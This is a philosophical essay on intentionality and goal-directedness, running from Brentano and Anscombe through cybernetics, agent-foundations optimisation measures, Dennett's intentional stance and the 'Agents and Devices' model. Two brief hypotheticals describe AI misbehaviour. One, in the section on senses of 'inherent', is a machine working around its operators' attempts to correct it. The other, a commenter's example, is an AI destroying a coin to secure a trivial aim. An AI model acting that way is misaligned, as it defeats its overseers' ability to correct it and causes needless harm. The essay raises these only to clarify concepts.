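# What it takes for a system to have a goal of its own: intentionality, agency and machines that predict and evaluate

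## Aboutness, goals and three meanings of "inherent"

A goal is an outcome that a person, an animal or a machine is trying to bring about. Philosophers, biologists and engineers all use the word, but they disagree about what counts as trying. Some identify it with feedback that steers a system toward a certain state. Others hold that a system has a goal when assuming it has one is the best way to predict its behavior, or when natural selection or training kept its parts because they had a certain effect, or when its activity keeps it in existence. The account closest to common sense requires an internal state that represents the outcome and guides action toward it. The dispute now matters in practice because engineers build systems in which one component predicts what will happen and another scores how good it would be, and it is unclear whether such a system wants anything.

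The Rhône reaches the Mediterranean, and a woman who sets out on foot from Lyon to see it may get there too. Both can get around obstacles. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills into another channel, and the woman consults her map. But only the woman seems to be trying to reach the sea. The difference is clearest when they fall short. If she falls ill in Avignon and goes home, she has failed, whereas the Okavango, which spreads out and evaporates in an inland delta in Botswana, has not failed at anything. Something in her was about the sea before she had ever seen it, and that determined what would count as success. No fact about a river, including its slope and supply of water, makes reaching the coast a success or evaporating in the desert a failure.

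### Intentionality and content

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for being about something. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the standard example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and it does not mean doing something on purpose. An intention to visit the sea has intentionality, but so does a memory, a fear or a painting of the sea.

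The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the medieval term back into use in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object (a desire, for example, is a desire for something) and that no physical phenomenon is. If he were right, no merely physical thing, whether a machine or a brain, could have a goal in the walker's sense. Dennett and Haugeland report that philosophers no longer generally accept this conclusion, and a lot of later work tries to show how a physical thing could have intentionality.

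The task is hard because aboutness differs from ordinary relations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano wrote in 1911 that someone who thinks must exist, while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Aboutness also depends on how a person conceives of the object. Dennett and Haugeland suppose that Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones then sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will.

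A state's content is what the state is about, or what would have to be the case for it to be true or satisfied. The belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others. On a rainy day, it misrepresents the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often treat this capacity for error as essential to representation. The simple theory that a mental state represents whatever causes it fails to meet this requirement. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the dusk and mistakenly thinks "cat". Since both foxes and cats can cause that state, the theory gives it the content "a cat or a small fox", which is true of the fox. The theory includes anything that can cause a state in the state's content, so it can never count the state as mistaken.

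### Why results do not fix a goal

A theory that defines goals only by results has the same problem. If a system's goal were whatever it brings about, no system could ever fail, because every shortfall would be a success at something else. The woman who got as far as Avignon would have had Avignon as her goal, and wearing out her boots would have been a goal too. Nor could arriving at her destination have caused her to walk, since an arrival that never happens causes nothing and one that does happen comes too late to have started the journey. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a person can desire a two-ton diamond even if no such diamond ever exists. The real object of that desire can't be the idea of the diamond, because the person already has the idea.

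The explanation for the walking must therefore lie in the walker's present state, in her history, or in what she would do if circumstances changed. The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), takes the last option. In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This allows for failure, since someone can be disposed to bring something about and not succeed. But it also implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Defenders therefore add that the creature must be disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the outcome about. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may be disposed to serve that way because of that belief, without wanting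 to double fault.

The added condition has another problem, because it uses belief to explain desire, and beliefs have content just as desires do. An account of how a physical system comes to be about an outcome must therefore still explain how beliefs get their content.

The encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories distinguishes what makes a state have any content at all from what makes it have one content rather than another. The same distinction applies to goals, so a theory should tell us both whether a system has a goal and which goal it has. The second question is easy to underrate. Suppose Nora wants tea. The entry on desire points out that she might want to possess a cup of tea or to drink one, soon or merely someday. Everything she does until the cup is in her hand fits several of these desires, so an observer who has watched her only that far can be confident that she wants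 something and still be wrong about what it is.

### Descriptive and directive states

A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the door is shut and another wants it shut. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher of action, gave the usual illustration of how the two differ in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list and his purchases disagree, and this alone is the mistake, then "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the detective's list and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the detective's list.

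A belief, like the detective's record, is a descriptive state, correct when it matches the world. A desire, like the shopper's list, is a directive state, satisfied when the world comes to match it. Philosophers say the two have opposite "directions of fit". The words on the two pieces of paper can be identical, so what makes one a record and the other an instruction is how each is connected to what the detective and the shopper do. The same ought to hold for states inside a brain or a machine.

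The exact connection has proved difficult to state. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a test based on causal role. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to survive the perception and dispose the person to change things. Sobel and Copp reply that an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The test could require that the driver take the perception to be accurate, but that would itself be a belief, so the test would use belief to define belief. They also describe a fair-weather fan whose wish for a team to win disappears once the team starts to lose, so that the wish looks like a belief by Smith's test.

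Some philosophers prefer a version of direction of fit on which beliefs ought to change to fit the world and the world ought to change to fit desires. Sobel and Copp answer that this version assumes the distinction between being true and being satisfied, which it was supposed to explain. Their objections count against using direction of fit to define belief and desire from scratch, but Anscombe's contrast is still useful for describing clear cases. The objections also rule out any quick test, such as checking whether a state persists despite contrary evidence, for sorting an unfamiliar system's states into beliefs and desires.

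### Original and derived intentionality

The shopper's list is about bread because the shopper uses it to buy bread. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from the intentions of someone who writes or reads the list. The shopper's own wish for bread doesn't seem to get its aboutness from anyone else, and philosophers who accept that appearance say the wish has original intentionality.

Dennett and Haugeland use a drinks machine to show how thoroughly derived an artifact's aboutness can be. The machine, built in the United States, goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into that state, and the owners call this an error. In Panama, the quarter-balboa was for some years struck from the same stock as the American quarter, so an ordinary vending machine could not tell them apart. If the machine is shipped there and its new owners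 install it to accept quarter-balboas, the quarter-balboa becomes the correct coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. The machine's internal workings are the same, but the line between its correct states and its mistakes has moved because people want something different from it.

On one common view, every artifact is in this position. A chess computer has the goal of defeating its opponent, but that goal belongs originally to the people who built the computer as a tool or a toy. People also say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. John Searle, the best-known defender of original intentionality, argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that people talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that such remarks are false if taken literally. The same article contains the Chinese room, in which a person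 who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, though he allows that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think.

Dennett takes the opposite side in the part of Dennett and Haugeland where he speaks for himself. He argues that if the shopper leaves the list at home and remembers it, whatever stores the items in the shopper's brain has exactly the same status as the ink on the paper. In his view, people differ from vending machines in complexity, and there is no deeper fact about what people's states mean. He concedes that many find the idea of such a fact irresistible. The vending machine example alone will not persuade them, because they agree with everything he says about the machine and disagree with him about people.

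### Three senses of "inherent"

A goal may be called inherent to a machine, or the machine's own, in three senses. It is interpreter-independent if the machine has it whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the machine that way. It is underived if it does not derive from the intentions of a maker or user. It is final if the machine pursues the outcome for its own sake, and not as a means to something further. Writers have used "intrinsic" for all three, which invites confusion. Dennett and Haugeland treat "original" and "intrinsic" intentionality as names for one property. A reader's comment under the online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* separates them, defining original intentionality as the kind that no other intentionality brought about and intrinsic intentionality as the kind that does not depend on interpretation. The commenter applies the same distinction to purposes.

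A purpose can be derived without being up to interpreters. As the essay notes, somebody made a hammer to drive nails, so its purpose comes from a maker. If it were buried for two thousand years and a museum then labeled it a ceremonial object, the museum would be wrong. New owners can give an old thing a new purpose, as happened with the vending machine, but what they did with it determines that purpose, not how a spectator interprets it.

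An owl hunting a vole is the reverse case. No maker or user gave the owl its goal. But interpretationist theories of desire, which the entry on desire attributes to Donald Davidson among others, hold that a creature has a desire in virtue of behaving in ways that make it legitimate to interpret it as having one. Someone who accepts such a theory can grant that the owl's goal is underived but deny that it is a fact independent of all interpretation.

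Finality varies separately from both. When Nora fills the kettle, boiling the water is her own goal by any ordinary standard, but she wants to boil it only to make tea. The chess computer's goal of winning was supplied by its programmers, but it is final within the program because the program doesn't treat winning as a means to anything else. A goal can also be partly final. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lie awake worrying.

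Searle would object to any claim that the chess computer's goal is interpreter-independent. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that hearts pump blood regardless of any observer, but that something is a computer only relative to an observer who assigns symbols to its physical states. If the assignment is loose enough, the wall behind him is running a word processor. Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations among states, would probably exclude the wall, though he thinks the symbols would still depend on an observer. This concession may matter more for goals than he allows. How the machine would move if the opponent's queen stood on another square is a physical fact about it, much as pumping is a fact about hearts, and a goal might rest on such facts without any appeal to symbols.

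Which of the three senses matters depends on the question. To explain or predict behaviour, we need to know what a system will do when its usual route is blocked, and it makes little difference where the goal came from. The origin makes little difference to safety either, because a machine that works around its operators' attempts to correct it is dangerous whether its goal came from someone else or is its own. But it matters a good deal whether the goal is final, since a machine that pursues something only as a means may drop it when a better means appears. Many people think that thwarting a creature's desires harms it, while a river has no desires for a dam to thwart. If a machine's goals are only a convenient way of describing it, there is likewise nothing in the machine to thwart. If they are interpreter-independent, it is at least an open question whether thwarting them harms the machine,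 and the answer may depend on whether harm also requires feelings.

### The parts of a system that predicts and evaluates

Four terms describe the artificial systems to which these distinctions apply. A predictor, or world model, is the component that estimates how things are or what an action would lead to. An evaluator scores actual or imagined states as better or worse. A planner proposes actions and uses the predictor and evaluator to choose among them. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. In a chess program, the predictor works out the board that would result from moving a knight, the evaluator scores that board, and the planner compares the scores of many possible moves before choosing one. A policy does not need the other parts. A table with one stored reply for every position would be a policy for playing chess, and it might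 play well without predicting or scoring anything during the game.

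## Goals as reliable success: feedback and optimisation

The simplest way to fit goals into physics is to identify a system's goal with an outcome it reaches reliably, from many starting points and despite interference. If the walker ended up in Avignon whichever town she started from, and found a way around every closed road, it would be natural to think she was trying to get there. A single arrival would not make Avignon her goal. The proposal doesn't require the system to have beliefs or desires, so it could apply to a machine as easily as to a person.

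### Negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to a short paper on purpose, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper takes a goal to be an end state in which the behaving object stands in "a definite correlation in time or in space" to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal, but a clock does not, even though its maker built it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend toward any final condition.

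The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that it responds to the error between its position and the target's in a way that makes the error smaller. A household thermostat works on the same principle. Suppose its owner sets it to 20°C. A metal strip inside it bends as the strip's temperature changes. When the strip cools to 19.5°C, it closes a switch and the furnace starts. The furnace warms the air, the air warms the strip, and at 20.5°C the strip opens the switch and the furnace stops. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the strip has cooled to 19.5°C and the cycle repeats. If someone opens a window, the strip cools sooner and the furnace runs for longer. The thermostat cannot detect windows. It responds to the gap between two temperatures, whatever caused it, and can therefore cope with disturbances that its designer never thought of.

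Feedback also doesn't require a future outcome to cause present behavior. The furnace starts because the strip in the thermostat is cold now. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could therefore treat purpose as a respectable subject for science.

Some feedback systems also predict. In Rosenblueth and colleagues' examples, an amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. A snake's strike is too fast to correct once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful, but they also write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the two statements can be reconciled because a signal from the prey sets off the strike, although only slower actions use such signals throughout.

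### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel and others turned the idea into a general theory of what Nagel called "directively organized" systems. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces it to two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon meets both conditions because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves. So does the human body, which keeps itself at about 37°C in hot and cold weather.

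On this theory, a system's goal depends only on how the system works now, not on its history or its maker's wishes. A thermostat that came together by accident would have the same goal as one from a factory. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon might be organized so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If the theory is right, even simple machines have goals that are underived and independent of any interpreter.

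Nagel was less sure about the second point. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes him recalling that physicists before Newton regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each kind of thing had its natural place. He concludes that it is at least an open question whether today's line between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis.

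### A marble, an empty mousehole and a missile that always misses

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom. If someone nudges it, it still settles there, and the further it strays up the side, the harder gravity pulls it back. The marble's behaviour appears to be both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom.

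The 1943 paper can exclude the marble because it allows only active behavior to be purposeful, meaning behavior for which the object itself supplies the energy. But it also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy comes from the air, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in 1950 to include passive purposeful behavior, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. It is hard to see how a definition could include the weighted wheel and exclude the marble.

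The theory also has trouble with searches for things that are not there. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse ever comes out. There is no mouse to send the cat signals, and nothing in its crouching shows whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. We could instead say that the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared, but Tugby shows that this condition can be false of a cat that is waiting for a mouse. Perhaps its owner would have produced some salmon at that moment, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. Requiring the cat's psychology to stay the same would rule out this case, but the condition would still be false of a bird of prey that aims to kill and only ever wounds. The condition is also too broad, because the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream as well.

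Adding "provided nothing gets in the way" does not help unless we can say what counts as getting in the way. A full list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the catch, the condition becomes trivial, since any cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it. No conditional of this kind will work for a program that searches for the largest prime number, because there can be no such number and so there are no circumstances in which the program would have found it.

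Tugby suggests exploring whether goal-directedness is a real and irreducible property of certain systems, one that explains why the conditionals hold when they do. The cat could then have its goal even when there is no mouse. But the theory would lose its main attraction, a test in plain causal terms for which systems have goals.

A system that always fails is even harder to account for. Suppose a missile corrects its heading in proportion to its error. If each correction removes half of the error, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. But if each correction is two and a half times the size of the error, 8 degrees to the left becomes 12 to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine like this, which is designed to hit a light but swings more and more widely and misses it. They compare it to a patient with damage to the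 cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as he brings a glass of water to his mouth. Such a machine reliably achieves wild swinging, and they can say that it misses its goal only because they introduced it as a machine that someone designed to hit the light.

A defender can answer that the missile at least turns toward the light every time, so its goal is the heading at which it would stop correcting, even if it never reaches it. I think this is a better theory, but it is no longer a theory of reliable success. It depends on the steering mechanism inside the missile, which the 1943 paper's method deliberately leaves out. The defender must also explain why the voltage that drives the steering counts as an error and not just a voltage.

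### Optimizing systems

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to define agents mathematically, have returned to the idea of reliable success, which they call optimization. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way.

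His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and repeated steps bring it to 1.41421. The program can still get there if someone overwrites the guess with another number while it is running, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The edges of the basin are fairly close, although Flint says that it includes every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then keeps moving further away, as the missile does.

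The definition excludes billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if someone moves one while they are rolling, and a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the water both starts and stays in the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A tree qualifies, because it grows toward its full size even after someone cuts off a branch. Flint stresses that no part of the tree does the optimizing while another part undergoes it. Likewise, he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver of a man working to make money is the optimizer, even though the man would fail without it.

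The marble and the Rhône also qualify as optimizing systems, the Rhône because rain that falls anywhere in its drainage basin tends to end up at the river's mouth. Flint accepts these results because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley is a weak case, because any barrier will stop it. If we add a robot that can lift the ball over barriers, the system can withstand far more disturbance.

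A property that Flint calls retargetability is more useful for our purposes. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the ball to a different place, with the same skill as before. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. By this standard a thermostat is closer to the robot than to the marble. Turning the dial changes only the temperature at which the furnace stops, whereas changing where the marble ends up requires reshaping the bowl. So in some systems a distinct part sets the outcome and the rest of the machinery brings it about. That may be the beginning of a directive state, but retargetability can't be necessary for having a goal, because an owl's appetite for voles would be no less its own if nobody could redirect it.

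### Counting how improbable a success is

An older proposal measures optimization by how hard the target was to hit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of any optimization. Let q be the baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The optimization power, in bits, is then

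log₂(1/q).

If the actual outcome is in the best 1/1024 of the baseline distribution, the power is log₂(1024), or 10 bits. If it is only in the best quarter, the power is 2 bits. For the worst possible outcome it is zero, because every outcome is at least as good.

This measure can handle failure, since a system can score badly against a given ordering. But somebody has to supply the ordering. Yudkowsky asks how we would know, after a coin has produced a random-looking string of thirty heads and tails, that no mind had wanted exactly that string. He answers that we should credit a system with preferences only if doing so shortens the overall description of what happens, which makes the ordering depend on what is useful for prediction.

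The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard a system tries. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only aim is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin and then search the universe for evidence that it had survived, and would still score only about 1 bit.

Choosing the baseline is a further difficulty. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines it as what we believe will happen either if we do nothing or if we take some default action. Neither definition tells us which baseline to use for the marble. Its coming to rest in the lowest 1/1024 of the bowl's surface counts as 10 bits of optimisation if the baseline scatters the marble evenly over the bowl, but about 0 if the baseline includes gravity, which makes that outcome practically certain. We would already have to know whether gravity is an optimiser to choose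 between these baselines.

Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, has made a similar objection about people. Imagine that a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. Suppose there are ten intersections, the driver can turn left or right at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes gets you there in time. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, your friend's success counts as 10 bits of optimisation power. But you think your friend knows the way, so you expect to arrive whichever turns he takes, and the power calculated from your beliefs is close to zero. To get the 10 bits back, you have to remove your friend's competence from your picture of the world but keep the car and the roads. Demski argues that you can do this only if you have already identified the agent, so the measure can't help you find one.

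A commenter replied that people do this all the time, such as when they ask how a typical person would have done in a friend's place. Demski agreed that it is often clear in practice but doubted that anyone could turn it into a general mathematical rule without assuming a way to detect agents.

### Endorsement

Demski's alternative uses an observer's real beliefs. Let P1 be the probabilities that one person, Alice, assigns, and P2 the probabilities that Bob assigns. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about some question X if

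P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p.

If Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it a probability of p too. The quotation marks are there because Bob's opinion is at first just another fact about the world for Alice, and treating it as an opinion about X requires interpretation.

Alice and Bob each give a hidden coin flip a one-half probability of heads. Then Bob looks. Alice still gives heads one half, but she knows that Bob is now nearly certain one way or the other. If she learned that he gave heads 99 percent, or 1 percent, she would adopt the same probability. She therefore endorses his belief. This requires her to think that Bob is better informed than she is and no more confident than he should be, but not that he is infallible. If Bob habitually announced "99 percent heads" without looking, his announcement would leave her at one half, and she would not endorse it.

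Demski then extends the definition from beliefs to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing some objective if, supposing that she wanted to achieve that objective herself and learned which action he had chosen, she would choose the same one. You endorse your friend in this sense. If you had the wheel and wanted to reach the airport, you would turn where he would turn. You can recognize him as an agent without first having to imagine the world without him. (Demski also uses endorsement in a theory of meaning, on which a symbol means what it has been optimized to correspond to.)

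Endorsement is either yes or no, so Demski adds a way to compare agents. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning what Bob chose, but would not still follow Bob after learning what Carol chose. Demski expected these comparisons to be transitive, but a commenter found a counterexample. The aim is to match a hidden coin by playing 0 or 1. Y and Z both peek at the coin, but Y gets it wrong a quarter of the time and Z one time in a hundred. X knows nothing about the coin but plays 1 exactly when Z is wrong. If you see what Y and Z did, you follow Z, who is right in about 97 percent of their disagreements. If you see what X and Y did, you follow Y, since X's move gives no information about the coin. Z therefore ranks above Y, and Y above X. But if you see what X and Z did, you can tell from X's move whether Z is right, and you do the opposite of what Z did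 when X plays 1. So Z does not rank above X, as transitivity would require. Demski wondered in reply whether some other comparison would be transitive.

Another commenter objected that children are plainly agents, although adults do nearly everything better. An adult who wanted a tower of blocks, for example, would not copy a toddler's method. Demski replied that children pursue their own aims in ways that surprise adults often enough to meet the definition, and that where they do not, we can judge them as an observer with less knowledge or less time to think would. The first reply is plausible, though limited. The second weakens the definition's appeal, which came from relying on what the observer really believes. A deliberately weakened observer is another artificial baseline, though a less troublesome one than a world with the agent deleted.

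The definition based on endorsement also fails to exclude the marble. Suppose Alice wants to mark the lowest point of an uneven bowl and can't find it by eye. She would put her mark wherever the marble came to rest, so by the definition she endorses the marble as minimizing its height.

### Which end state is the goal?

Suppose a lamp just below the thermostat keeps the metal strip five degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The furnace now holds the strip at about 20°C and the room at about 15°C. If a goal is whatever outcome a system reaches most reliably, the thermostat has made no mistake, although the people in the room will say it has been fooled. It reliably controls the temperature of the strip, and it kept the room at 20°C only while the room and the strip were at the same temperature.

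The same reasoning applies to anything that steers by its senses. A falcon that dives at a decoy has failed to catch a pigeon, but it has succeeded in closing in on something that looks like one, and it does that more often than it catches pigeons. If we identify a system's goal by what it achieves most reliably, we will always choose the description under which it fails least. This repeats the fault of the simple causal theory of content, which could not count Joan's thought about the fox as a mistake. There are also less sensible descriptions to rule out. *Defining optimization* points out that one could claim, for any course of events, that its exact outcome was what the system was optimizing for. The paper does not treat this as a serious threat, but accepts that a good definition has to deal with it.

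Some defenders of the approach would say that this asks too much of it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) develops Nagel's theory into one on which a surrounding field directs a system toward its goal, as polarized light from the sky directs a dung beetle. The paper holds that goal-directedness requires no intentionality. The word can reasonably be used this way, for the degree to which a system's behavior is organized around reaching some outcome. A thermostat has a fair amount of goal-directedness in this sense, and a marble has a little. But a system can then be goal-directed even if its states are not about anything, and a thermostat can be goal-directed even if no fact makes its goal the temperature of the room rather than that of the strip.

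Nahas thinks the problem is more basic, because a goal has to be somebody's, and cybernetics left out the agent whose goal it is. Whether or not that is true of every goal, it is true of the thermostat's. 20°C in the room is the right outcome, and 20°C in the strip only a means to it, because the people who live there want to be warm.

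## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

If the thermostat gets its goal from people who want to be warm, something must make it true that they want this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people want to be warm if crediting them with that desire is part of the best way to predict what they will do, even if nobody has found the desire in their brains. He says the same of the thermostat, although its behaviour supports a much thinner set of beliefs and desires than a person's does.

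### Three ways to predict

Dennett began to develop this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies of prediction, which Dennett calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts an object's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. This should work for anything, but the calculations are usually too difficult to carry out. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the method fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.

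Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. She works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by capturing it. She needn't know anything about the program. She can seldom predict the exact move this way, but she may be left with only half a dozen worth considering.

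Dennett illustrates the power of the method with a telephone call. An observer hears Mrs. Gardner repeat that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then ask for a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who relied on physics alone could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and every touch of the brakes along the way, and would be baffled that the human managed without those calculations.

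Dennett concludes that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires. Its beliefs and desires are those in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. The system's origin makes no difference, so both an owl and a chess computer can pass this test.

The test excludes objects whose behaviour we can predict just as well without attributing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to match, so we learn nothing from the intentional stance. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that we could not get in any other practical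 way. Lightning is an intermediate case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and this way of thinking helped the electrician to protect a water pump.

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat also applies to the lamp case, which left it unclear whether the thermostat's goal was the temperature of the room or that of its own metal strip. He points out that the same control mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It has no concept of heat, and at most it "believes" that something is too high or too low. Suppose we add an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear for complaints about the cold, and let the device buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. The device would then have several ways to detect that a lamp was warming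 its strip, and anyone who assumed that its goal was only the strip's temperature would predict its behaviour badly. Dennett says that adding such connections eventually settles the interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

### Useful fictions or real patterns

A goal that exists because it helps somebody predict behaviour sounds like a useful fiction. Instrumentalism is the view that beliefs and desires are such fictions, and Dennett has invited the charge that he holds it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs, desires, or other intentional phenomena". Robert Nozick raised the worry by imagining Martians who could predict us entirely by physics. We would be to them what thermostats are to engineers, and it would seem that we have beliefs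 only from the point of view of observers who aren't very clever.

Dennett replies that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a "perfectly objective" fact. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers. But if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

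*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the reply more precise using data compression. Dennett prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and adds some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the alternating blocks and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As errors are added, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the complete list, and then there is no pattern. So a person can really want to save money even if she sometimes wastes it, provided that attributing the desire to her still shortens the description of what she does.

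The definition also rules out shortening a description by inventing a name for one particular picture. Calling a picture "F" and sending just that letter doesn't count as a short description, because a general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, and most of those names would have to be about 900 bits long. For the same reason, a desire invented to fit one piece of behaviour, like the lectern's, doesn't shorten the description of that behaviour.

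Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about how many of their eight neighbours are on. The rule is enough to predict every cell perfectly. In principle, a pattern of about ten trillion cells could form a working computer that plays chess. Suppose two observers both know the rule and the state of every cell. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by working out which move was best, whereas one who used only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

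This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it doesn't guarantee that a system has one goal and not another. Dennett imagines two people who bet on a series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and makes many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern the correct one. He accepts that two interpretations of a person could also be equally good, though he thinks this hardly ever happens in practice. On his theory, then, it is an objective matter whether a system can be predicted as a pursuer of goals, but there may be no fact about which goal it pursues.

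### Agents and devices

Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Sussex turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. If it is a device, a rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it chooses outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. The two hypotheses start out equally probable, so by Bayes' rule

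P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over possible goals, and D is the corresponding figure for devices.

The calculation depends on how well each kind of description predicts the behaviour and how simple it is. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues accept that there is a strong case for taking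 the intentional stance towards this network, even though it is purely reactive.

One test of the method used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses explained each move by the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, while the agent hypotheses explained it by the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than a hundred million to one in favour of the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one in favour of the agent explanation. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The method classified following the walls as device behaviour. It classified random movement the same way, with a probability of 92 percent,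 although neither kind of hypothesis predicted the random moves well and the method has no third option.

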